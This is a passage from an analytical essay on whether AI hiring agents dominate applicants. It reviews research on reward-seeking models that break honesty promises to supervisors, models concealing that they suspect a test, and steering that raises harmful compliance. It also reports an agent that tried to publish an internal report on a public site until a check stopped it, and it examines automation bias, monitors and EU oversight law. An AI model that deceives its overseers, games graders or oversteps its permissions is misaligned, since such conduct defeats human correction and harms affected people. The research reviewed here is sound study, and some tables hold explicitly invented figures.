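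Yet Gilg and colleagues found "no clear persona-independent preference attractor", meaning no common set of preferences towards which all the personas leaned. Strengthening the direction in Gemma made the evil persona more evil and the contrarian persona more contrarian. Similarly, two rival candidates in an election presumably use the same parts of the brain to want victory, so a drug that strengthened wanting would make both campaign harder without making them want the same winner.

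The difference between a shared mechanism and shared aims matters to Dana in practice. If all of a model's personas had the same aims, the firm could rename Robin and rewrite its character, and she would still be dealing with an agent that had those aims. If the personas share only the mechanism behind their preferences, a new persona may have new aims, which the firm controls by writing the prompt. A shared mechanism also gives power to anyone who can alter the model's activations. In Gemma, pushing the activations along the same direction raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%.

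Even the shared mechanism may not be general. The researchers could not steer Qwen in the same way, and the probe barely transferred between Qwen's default Assistant and a version fine-tuned into a sadist. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may have to use the same machinery for all its personas, while a larger one has the capacity to keep them separate. If they are right, the sharing could be weaker still in the biggest commercial models.

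Self-preference is a behavioural example of the same pattern. For *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to match their own names and their rivals' names with good and bad words. On its public website, GPT-4o favoured "GPT" over "Gemini" in 98% of its answers. Through the API, where it wasn't told which model it was, the figure fell to 53%. Adding one line that identified it as ChatGPT raised the figure to 94%. When the line identified it as Gemini, GPT-4o favoured Gemini almost every time.

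The effect appeared in eight models and carried over to judgements of job candidates who had some connection with the model's supposed identity. Telling Google's Gemini to be neutral did not remove it. So these models seem to share a rule, roughly "favour whatever I am". But models that share this rule can still favour opposing sides, just as two selfish people can be enemies. Whoever writes the line telling the model what it is decides who benefits. A staffing firm could bias Robin towards a particular company, deliberately or by accident, by telling it that it belongs to that company.

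### Whether preferences affect what models do

An AI agent's preference can make someone lose a job only if it affects what the agent does when nobody is asking about preferences. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested for such effects in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, using five leading models, which they do not name, and 72 possible recipients of donations. They measured how much each model liked each recipient, then had users in separate conversations ask for advice about where to give money. All five models recommended the recipients they preferred. When the user offered a choice of two, the correlation between preference and recommendation was at least 0.94 for every model.

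The models also refused to give advice more often when they liked the recipients less. Three of the models cited neutrality in 27% to 30% of their refusals involving the least-liked quarter of recipients, but in only 1% or 2% of those involving the most-liked quarter. A user who reads that the model has to stay neutral couldn't tell that it was less neutral about other recipients.

Preferences had much less influence on tasks with a right answer. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to reading questions would win money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they liked, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. Even the statistically significant differences were tiny, with one model's accuracy rising from 88.9% to 89.5% between the least and most preferred recipients. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks that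 required tools, such as web research and hacking puzzles, but they tested only ten recipients and could have missed a small one. *Value Leakage* (2026), however, found that models' persistence in an agentic task depended on who would receive the donation.

Robin's work is more like the donation advice than the hacking puzzles. There is no answer key for which five applicants are best, so a preference can affect the choice without producing anything that looks like a mistake. The lack of an effect on the puzzles should therefore do little to reassure Dana.

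Other experiments show that some measured preferences carry over poorly to other tasks. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to standard preference tests with their moves in strategic games. The models appeared to care more about their partner's winnings and the environment in the tests than in the games. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* also reports a gap between the coherent utilities it measured and the models' behaviour.

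The gap between what models say they prefer and what they choose comes partly from how researchers ask. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared models' stated preferences among 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, with the preferences revealed by their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, the two rankings correlated at about 0.2. When it could answer "depends" or "equal" to the abstract questions, the correlation rose to about 0.7, because weak preferences dropped out. But when models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and for many models the correlation fell to zero or below.

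Forcing a choice can thus make an agent appear to have a preference when it has hardly any, which is a good reason not to infer a will from every ranking. But Robin's job also forces a choice. Robin has to send five names and can't write "it depends", so a preference too weak to be much evidence about Robin could still keep Dana off the list whenever she is otherwise level with someone else.

### Training a model to please its grader

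Training may produce the strongest candidate for an aim that carries over from task to task. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many tasks, an automated *grader* scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The model may learn to do what the developer intended, but it may also learn to work out what the grader scores highly and supply that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*.

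The two are hard to tell apart because they produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. Reward-seeking is also different from cheating. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming test but holds back because it expects the grader to notice. The model does what its developers want, but it would lose its reason to do so if nobody were checking.

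To separate the two motives, Højmark and colleagues gave models false beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader preferred one thing and the developer's leaders preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy does what the grader preferred in its documents, the model is reward-seeking.

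They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model could finish its work only by breaking a promise of honesty to its supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of the belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78 between the two stages.

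There is a general reason to expect this. Suppose a developer trains an agent with 1,000 practice attempts. If the attempts are split evenly between two kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can earn reward in up to 500 of them. If they are split among a hundred kinds, each such trick can earn reward in only ten, but working out what the grader rewards could help in all 1,000. *Physics of RL* explores this idea with a simple mathematical model and hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, reward-seeking can prevail even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a formal framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait spread during training, which could help test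 such arguments. If the hypothesis is right, it poses a problem for developers, who vary the training because they want agents that can handle many kinds of work.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) used the same method to test the open model Olmo 3 before and after such training, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues also warn that a model may seek reward in one setting and not in another, and most of their tests involved programming.

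A reward-seeking agent would be an unusual dominator because its aim would stay the same while its treatment of people changed with whatever was rewarded. Its developer would not have intended that aim, and the agent would carry it from one job to the next, which is more than anyone has shown for a model's preferences among countries or charities. Suppose Robin treats the share of its candidates who get hired as its score. The firm tells it to ignore career breaks, but employers dislike them, so Robin finds other reasons to leave Dana out. If the firm notices, it can change the score, and Robin will treat Dana differently. If it doesn't, nobody controls how Robin treats her, and Robin is pursuing its own aim at her expense.

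### Testing Robin under several prompts

An assessor could look for steady preferences by measuring *r* in different conditions. They would write pairs of fictional applications that differ only in experience and career breaks, and adjust the numbers until Robin chose each applicant about half the time. They would do this with Robin's usual persona and with a brusque auditor, in reports and in emails, and then again after telling the agent to ignore career breaks. Repeating each condition would show how much *r* varies by chance. Here are invented results for three agents:

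| Agent | Robin, report | Robin, email | Auditor, report | Robin, report, told to ignore breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 |

Agent A marks applicants down for career breaks in every condition, and barely changes when told to stop. If nobody trained it to do this, it has the best claim of the three to a will of its own. Agent B also marks applicants down in every condition, though by varying amounts, but it stops when told to. It may be guessing what employers want. Agent C's preference depends on its persona, and as an auditor it even counts a break in an applicant's favour. The firm could change C's goals by rewriting the prompt, but to change A's it would have to replace the model.

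The models that firms could rent in 2026 seem to fall mostly between B and C. Trhlik and colleagues found B's pattern when they changed the task, and Gilg and colleagues found something like C's when they changed the persona. But the evidence on personas is mixed. Slama and colleagues cite a study by Lee and colleagues in which models' value judgements stayed much the same under many personas, while Trhlik and colleagues cite several studies in which personas reliably shifted them. A model could easily resemble A on one subject and C on another, so the assessor has to test the preferences that matter for the job.

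All of this assumes that Robin treats fictional applicants as it would treat real ones. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that a linear probe could tell test prompts from real ones using the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, so the information is available to the model, whether or not it uses it. An assessor can't count on noticing if a model does use it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on pre-release tests, that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A model's writing may not reveal that it suspects a test. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, earlier tests by the AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

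A model that suspects it is being tested can make the results misleading by hiding a preference or faking one. Agent A might hide its dislike of career breaks and score 0 in every condition. A reward-seeking agent might show the same admirable preferences under every persona because it had worked out what the assessor hoped to see. Højmark and colleagues quote a model that said it should side with users because graders would reward that. They put the false beliefs used in their tests into the model's weights, partly so that nothing in the prompt would reveal the test, but a firm that rents its model usually cannot do this.

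The firm could mix the fictional applications into a copy of a live batch, with the usual spelling mistakes and formatting, and run the copy through the same harness. Robin would have fewer clues that anything was unusual, and no real applicant would lose a place to an invented one.

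## Measuring how much the agent does without human review

Even an agent with a will of its own, as Agent A may have, can't keep Dana out of a job if a recruiter reads her application, disagrees with the ranking and sends her name to the employer. An agent in that position is an adviser. It may sway the recruiter, as a trusted colleague might, but the recruiter and the firm hold the power over Dana.

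Human review can therefore rule an agent out as a dominator even if the agent has lasting goals and steady preferences. But like the firm's off switch, review protects Dana only if the firm chooses to use it, unless the reviewer answers to her or to an institution acting for her.

The review also has to be effective, meaning the reviewer has the time, information and authority to change the outcome, and sometimes does. Information is the easiest to overlook. A recruiter who sees only Robin's two-line summary of each applicant is reviewing Robin's description of Dana, which can misrepresent her.

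### Approvals, interruptions and appeals

A firm can involve people in Robin's work at different points. With *prior approval*, Robin drafts the shortlist and the refusals, and the harness holds them until a recruiter approves them. As long as the recruiter actually judges each decision, Robin cannot interfere with anyone on its own.

With *monitoring*, a recruiter watches Robin act and can interrupt, so Robin has power for as long as the recruiter takes to react. That delay matters a great deal if Robin can email 200 refusals in a minute, but hardly at all if Robin is moving files between folders, because the recruiter can move them back.

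An *appeal* comes after the decision. Dana starts it herself, so it comes closest to the control that Pettit requires. But she has to know that Robin refused her, and she needs an answer before someone else gets the job.

*Review in name only* can look like real review on an organisation chart. A recruiter may click "approve" two hundred times in a morning, or the appeals address may send only automatic replies. Written policies won't show this, so an assessor needs evidence of what reviewers actually do.

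### How often people step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) drew on two kinds of data. The company could follow whole sessions of Claude Code, its programming agent. For agents that other businesses had built on its models, it could see only individual *tool calls* (requests to use a tool), and it sampled 998,481 of them. Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data, so they had Claude classify it.

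At the time, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from the user's message until Claude stops working.

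Anthropic thinks that experienced users move from approving actions to monitoring them, which is plausible. But users were supplying missing context or correcting Claude in only 32% of interruptions, and in another 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they add context or corrections in only about 3% of turns.

A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the tool calls. That share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to take an irreversible action, such as sending an email to a customer.

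Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. Its researchers checked Claude's classifications and found that Claude was nearly always right when it identified no human involvement, but it sometimes identified involvement where there was none. For example, an agent that moderates users' messages reads human writing, but those users are not supervising it. However, a customer's staff might check an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see them.

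These figures should not reassure Dana much. The person involved is usually whoever gave the agent its task, and that person may not have looked at what it did to anyone else. Whether an action can be reversed also depends on whose position we consider. The firm can change "rejected" back to "shortlisted" in its database at any time, but Dana's chance ends when the employer hires someone. Nearly half of the tool calls came from software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

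Two later sets of figures suggest that people were leaving more to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. That division may be sensible in programming, but in hiring the "how" can include choosing the applicants, as when the firm tells Robin to "pick good people". The analysis leaves out sessions that run without a user present, which make up a substantial share of activity.

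Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with those requests switched off. The company then replaced human approval of every action with an automated check as the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

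### Which products run alone

Staufer and colleagues compared the 30 agents in their index on a five-level scale based on the user's role. The user directs the work as an *operator* at level 1, is a *collaborator*, a *consultant* and an *approver* at levels 2 to 4, and is only an *observer* at level 5.

| Type of product | Number in the index | Usual levels | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
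| Chat assistants | 12 | 1–3 | Respond after each set of actions |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4–5 | Little once a task begins, though some ask before payments or logins |
| Business agents during set-up | 13 | 1–2 | Choose the triggers, actions and limits |
| Business agents once running | The same 13 | 3–5 | Often nothing while a task runs |

Robin belongs in the last row. A manager sets it up with some care, and after that a new application starts it. HubSpot's Breeze, one of the products in the index, requires approval for actions by default, but an agent that starts automatically can work in the background without approval.

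Even an attentive recruiter may lack a suitable way to step in. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that act autonomously did not. On some business platforms, the only option was to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. If Robin ran on one of those platforms, a recruiter who saw it about to refuse Dana would have to let it continue or stop its work on every vacancy in the city.

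Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and demonstrations, and rated the most capable version a customer could readily set up. Their levels therefore describe what the products allowed at the end of 2025. A cautious firm could add its own reviewers, and a chat assistant can move up the scale when a user asks it to do a long research task.

### Reviewers who stop looking

Human review of every decision will not help if the reviewer goes along with the machine, a tendency known as *automation bias*. To test for something like this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came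 after 50 or more others. The company's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users and may have been more careless. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that its new default was better than human approval. Neither point explains why refusals fell as the session went on. People may tire or learn that approving is nearly always right.

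The 97% approval rate is weaker evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. But users rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presented. Plans come up less often and give the user a real choice. A staffing firm might therefore get better review by asking a recruiter to judge ten complete shortlists, with the applications attached, than by asking for two hundred separate approvals.

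An automated check doesn't get tired, and the one in Claude Code blocked dangerous commands at the same rate however long the session lasted. But it is designed to catch actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Marking Dana "rejected" in the firm's database is none of these, so a similar check would let Robin do it. The check protects the operator from the agent, but Dana can't influence its rules or invoke it.

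### One researcher and dozens of agents

Large teams of agents can work too fast for people to review each step. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of Claude agents had worked on it for 11 days under one researcher, Tianyi Peng. His mathematical guidance was limited to occasional instructions such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". The agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They averaged about 820 lines a minute, faster than anyone could read.

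Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a similar project from the following month. The company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines in 24 days, or about 1,250 a minute.

In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described an experiment that also removed the researcher's steering. A thousand agents reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. People supplied 60 statements to prove, along with some earlier results. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, and the harness sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time left. A person who stayed awake for the whole run and divided their attention equally would have had 1.7 minutes for each agent.

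Software supervised the agents instead. A classifier checked each command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions. Even with so little human review, the agents dominated nobody, because they had no internet access and no power over anyone's job, loan or reputation.

The mathematicians could leave most of the proof unread because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. A staffing firm could copy the rest of the arrangement, with a lead agent handing out vacancies to hundreds of helpers, but it would have no program to check whether Dana should have come fifth or sixth. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that existing institutions assume oversight at human speed is sufficient. Where human review is too slow, Lean can still check proofs, but we have no comparable way to check decisions about people.

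### An agent that stops to ask

Agents sometimes ask for human input when no rule requires it. Anthropic's February study found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% of stops it requested approval before acting. Anthropic regards these pauses as an important kind of oversight.

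Republican theorists have a strong reason to disagree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lovett holds that the powerful cannot even reduce domination by regulating themselves. Pettit says that domination persists until an external check removes or replaces the option to interfere, or puts it "cognitively off the menu". If Claude decides when to ask a human, it also decides when to act without asking, so its asking is not an external check.

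When an agent pauses to ask permission, the user gets a real chance to say no. The user could have refused, for example, when the expenses agent asked whether to fetch the company's policy. If the harness would have blocked the agent from fetching it without asking, the user's control came from that block. Otherwise, the user had a say only because the agent asked.

Suppose Robin consults a recruiter whenever it doubts a refusal. It doesn't doubt its refusal of Dana, because it is sure that a career break makes her a poor candidate. The recruiter never sees her case or any other mistake that Robin makes with confidence, so these consultations don't protect Dana from the preference most likely to harm her.

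Pettit does allow that an internal restraint can reduce domination, but only if it disables the holder of power, as a deep-seated neurosis might. If training made a model unable to refuse anyone without asking first, that might qualify. Current training seems to produce only a tendency to ask. Anthropic admits that Claude may not stop at the right moments and gives an example from inside the company. When Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, and an automated check stopped it. An agent unable to act without permission would not have tried.

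One could also object that republicans care too little about character. The encyclopedia discusses Melvin Rogers, who draws on nineteenth-century Black American republicans such as Martin Delany and David Walker. They wanted white Americans to stop regarding Black people as inferior, which laws alone could not achieve. Rogers is right that people can object to a dominator's attitudes as well as its power, but his argument calls for good character in addition to external checks, not instead of them.

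A pause is an external check when something outside the agent requires it and holds the action until a person answers. In Claude Code, for example, if the automated check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user for approval, whether or not Claude would have asked. An assessor measuring review should count pauses like these and leave out voluntary ones. Voluntary pauses may still reveal something about the agent's will, for instance if Robin consults recruiters about every kind of refusal except those involving career breaks.

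### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even when a firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, put their own case and contest the decision. Dana could start this process herself, so it is closer to an external check than anything the firm arranges for its own benefit.

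Firms could avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by having someone click "approve". European data-protection authorities try to prevent this with guidance that requires meaningful involvement from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case in which a lender had turned someone down after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants would be left without an explanation, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency, which could, would not count as having made a decision.

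Under the ruling, whether a score counts as a decision therefore depends on what people do with it. The same test can be used to tell whether an agent is only advising. An employer chooses freely among Robin's five names, but Robin's ranking determines the outcome for everyone left off the list. If courts extend the reasoning from credit scores to shortlists, the firm could not avoid Article 22 by arguing that a human makes the final choice.

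Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying too much on its output, override that output and stop the system. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include hiring and credit scoring.

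None of this binds Robin's firm yet. The duty for Annex III systems was due to start in August 2026, but Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation postponed it to 2 December 2027 without changing it. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, the law takes full effect in 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the amendments have only given the EU more time.

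Even after the duty takes effect, it may do little for a particular applicant. Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to override Robin, but it doesn't require the overseer to review the decision to reject Dana. The overseer will also normally work for the firm. Article 22 gives Dana more control if she finds out that software turned her down.

### How many of 1,000 refusals get effective review?

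Suppose Robin refuses 1,000 applicants in a month, and the firm requires a recruiter to approve every refusal. The firm can truthfully report that people review 100% of them. An assessor asks for the logs and checks each refusal against the requirements in order, removing it at the first one it fails. The figures here are invented.

| Requirement | Refusals left |
|---|---|
| A recruiter clicked "approve" | 1,000 |
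| The recruiter opened the file first | 300 |
| The file stayed open for two minutes, long enough to read it | 120 |
| The file contained the application, not just Robin's summary | 90 |
| The recruiter could still put the applicant back on the list | 80 |

Another 25 applicants appeal, and ten of them get a proper answer from a person while the job is still open. In total, 90 of the 1,000 refusals (9%) had a review that could have changed the outcome.

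The assessor also has to find out whether these reviews change outcomes. Recruiters reversed four of the 80 refusals they examined properly. That could mean that Robin is nearly always right or that the recruiters defer to it. To find out which, the assessor adds 20 fictional applicants who plainly deserved a place, marks them as refused, and passes them to the recruiters in the usual way. The recruiters reverse ten of these refusals.

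If the recruiters also catch half of Robin's real mistakes, their four reversals imply that about eight of the 80 refusals, or 10%, were wrong. At that rate, about 91 of the 910 people without an effective review were wrongly refused. This assumes the 80 were typical. If the recruiters had picked doubtful cases to review, the rate among the rest would probably be lower.

Reviewing a small share of decisions can still limit an agent's power if the firm chooses them well. Suppose Robin wrongly refuses 50 people a month because of career breaks, and the firm picks 80 of the month's 1,000 refusals at random for a proper review. Each of the 50 has an 8% chance of being picked, and the recruiter then has a 50% chance of noticing the mistake, so each mistake has a 4% chance of being caught. The chance that all 50 go unnoticed is about 0.96⁵⁰, or 13%. Over two months, the chance that every mistake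 goes unnoticed falls to about 2%.

Most of the 50 would still lose their chance at the job, so random review gives Dana little protection in any one month. But it gives the firm a good chance of discovering what Robin is doing, if recruiters record their reasons and someone looks for a pattern. Random review works only if Robin has no influence over which files the recruiters see. If they review only the refusals that Robin marks as doubtful, and Robin is confident about all 50, they will find none of them.

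## Measuring control over jobs and credit

How much power an agent has over Dana's working life depends on where else she can go, as well as on who checks its decisions. A refusal that nobody reviews does her little harm if another agency will put her forward the next day, but a great deal if every office job in the city goes through Robin.

### When a decision-maker becomes a gatekeeper

A decision-maker becomes a gatekeeper when it controls something people need, they have few other ways to get it, and going without it hurts them. A nightclub bouncer isn't a gatekeeper in this sense, because the people he turns away can go to another club or go home without much harm. If a gatekeeper also gives no reasons and hears no appeals, people have no way to check its power. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) calls such decision points bottlenecks, and warns that people who repeatedly fail at a severe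 one may be locked out of many paths at once.

An assessor can measure each of these conditions. To find out how much the good matters, they can ask what share of an applicant's household income depends on it.

Counting the alternatives is harder than it looks. Suppose 80% of the city's office vacancies go through Robin's firm, 15% through a second agency, and 5% directly through employers. Economists often measure concentration by squaring the shares and adding them up. Dividing 1 by the total gives the equivalent number of equal-sized routes:

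1 / (0.8² + 0.15² + 0.05²) ≈ 1.5

So Dana's three routes count as about one and a half equal ones. That figure is still too high if the second agency rents the same model as Robin's firm and gives it similar instructions. A better measure would follow the people Robin refuses and count how many reach an interview by another route.

To estimate how much a refusal harms a candidate, the assessor can compare the people Robin ranks fifth, the last it sends to the employer, with the people it ranks sixth. The two groups are usually almost equally good, so if people in sixth place stay out of work longer on average, most of the difference is probably due to the refusal. Comparing everyone Robin accepted with everyone it refused wouldn't isolate this effect, because the refused group may have been weaker candidates who would have struggled anyway.

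Finally, the assessor can count how many refused applicants receive a specific and accurate reason, and how many get an answer to an appeal in time. The assessor can check whether a reason is accurate by changing the fact it mentions. If Robin told Dana that she lacked payroll experience, adding three years of it to a copy of her application should improve her ranking.

The results here are invented, and the last one carries over from the ten successful requests for a proper answer among Robin's 1,000 refusals.

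| Condition | Measure | Result for Robin |
|---|---|---|
| The good matters | Share of household income that depends on it | 70% |
| Alternatives are few | Refused applicants who reach an interview by another route within three months | 12% |
| Refusal is costly | Extra time out of work for sixth place compared with fifth | 3 weeks |
| Reasons are lacking | Refused applicants who get a specific, accurate reason | 0% |
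| Appeals are lacking | Refused applicants who get a proper answer in time | 1% |

A human recruiter or a spreadsheet in Robin's place could produce the same results. The measures describe the power that comes with the position, so the assessor still has to ask whose will determines how that power is used.

### Ten employers and one verdict

When several employers use the same model, people can have fewer alternatives than there are employers. If ten employers each reject half of their applicants independently, the chance that all ten reject a given person is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If they all follow the same model's decision, anyone rejected by one is rejected by all ten, and the chance is 1 in 2.

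Each employer rejects half of its applicants in both cases, so an employer that audited only its own hiring would notice no difference, even though the number of people rejected by every employer had risen about five-hundredfold.

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) uses a similar example to show how shared software can produce all-or-nothing outcomes. It assumes that every company uses the same deterministic system, meaning one that always gives the same answer to the same input, and has the same hiring criteria. Employers might instead share a few systems between them. With *m* independent verdicts among the ten employers, the chance of total rejection is (1/2)ᵐ:

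| Independent verdicts among ten employers | Chance that all ten reject someone |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |

Partial reliance on one model also raises the chance that every employer rejects an applicant. If each employer follows the shared verdict half the time and otherwise decides independently with even odds, that chance is about 2.8%. This is far below the 50% under full reliance, but 29 times the figure for fully independent employers.

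A language-model agent isn't fully deterministic, which helps some applicants. If Dana is close to the cut-off, ten runs of the same agent may not all reject her. This randomness isn't evidence that the agent has a will, but it can give her some protection. It won't help someone the model consistently ranks near the bottom.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) objects that this kind of reasoning overlooks how hiring works. Employers have posts to fill, and a firm that can't get its first choice hires the best remaining applicant. If ten firms have one post each and eleven people apply, one person is left without a job whether the firms share a ranking or each use their own, though it probably won't be the same person. On this view, shared models change who misses out but not how many people do, except that some posts may go unfilled when firms compete for the same few candidates.

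That is a good reason not to use the one-in-two figure as a forecast of unemployment. But the model's power over Dana does not depend on how many people are out of work. If the shared model penalizes career breaks enough to rank her eleventh, that penalty alone leaves her without a job, and it will do so again whenever the same eleven people compete. With ten separate rankings, she would go without a job only if all ten decision-makers turned her down.

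### How alike deployed systems are

The best evidence from real hiring comes from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications made through pymetrics to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The games measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a classifier to distinguish the play of at least 50 of the client's current employees from that of random people in its database. An applicant who scores below 0.5 is marked "do not recommend", which the researchers treat as a rejection.

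The average rejection rate was 41.8%. If every position had rejected that share independently, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would have been rejected from all four, but 10% were. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, about 21 (4%) were rejected from all ten, while independent rejections at the average rate would predict fewer than one. When Bommasani and colleagues allowed for differences between positions, they still found that total rejection was more common than chance would predict, however many applications people made.

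Part of the explanation is that pymetrics reused people's results. An applicant could take the tests only once every 330 days, so one poor set of results could affect every application they made for most of a year. In 42 cases, positions at different companies used exactly the same model, so an applicant who failed at one company was certain to fail at the other.

The figures for repeat applicants may exaggerate the effect, since people who find work tend to stop applying, and those who reach a tenth application may have failed more often than most. A simulation avoided this problem by scoring 939 randomly chosen applicants on positions they had not applied for. Every applicant passed at least 52 of the 495 models. But when the researchers restricted each person to positions like those they had sought, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 1 in 1,000.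 If the models had been independent, ten applications would have been enough.

Bommasani and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies, and found that total rejection was about as common as independent decisions would make it. They suggest that the extra agreement in the pymetrics data may be specific to centralised algorithmic screening. The comparison does not quite establish that, because the fictional applicants had similarly attractive qualifications, which gave employers little difference in quality to agree about, whereas real applicants vary a good deal. The pymetrics study had no independent measure of applicants' quality, so some of the people who were rejected everywhere may have been unsuitable for every job.

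Averages can also hide how a gatekeeper treats particular groups. Across all pymetrics applications, Black applicants passed 52.5% of the time and white applicants 58.3%, a gap that would not normally prompt investigation under American employment guidelines. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions disadvantaged Black applicants enough to meet the guidelines' standard for investigation, and those positions received a quarter of all applications from Black people. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a similar result from an audit of a public employment service. In about 497,000 records of candidates matched to vacancies, overall equality hid differences by salary and age.

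The pymetrics classifier has considerable influence over who gets a job. An employer influences it mainly by choosing which employees it is trained on. The employer probably couldn't say what the classifier then scores highly, so replacing it with another might change the results a great deal. But like a loan formula, the classifier has no discretion, because it always gives the same gameplay the same score. So if anyone dominates these applicants, it is the employer or pymetrics.

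### Whether different language models agree

Language models have more discretion, and using several different models does not guarantee independent decisions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to give the same answer even when they are wrong. It also simulated hiring markets, ranging from ones where all firms use the same model to ones where firms decide completely independently.

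In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten open models from ten developers. In each trial, a model read a vacancy and two profiles and chose whom to call back. The researchers varied the name and graduation date on one profile to suggest a different race, gender or age, and ran each version 20 times, swapping the order of the profiles halfway. They counted a profile as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose it less than half the time.

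If ten models each chose between two profiles independently and with even odds, they would exclude about 1.1% of profiles by this definition. The actual figure was 5.6% for *base* models, which have had only the first stage of training, and 17.3% for the finished versions of the same models.

Much of this agreement was about who suited the job. After the later training, the models' choices depended more on how well a profile's skills, degree and past job titles matched the vacancy. Each profile also faced the same rival in every model's test, so an applicant could lose ten times because that one rival was strong. In a real labour market, applicants would face different rivals. The 17.3% is therefore better as evidence that models judge applicants similarly than as an estimate of how many people they would keep out of work.

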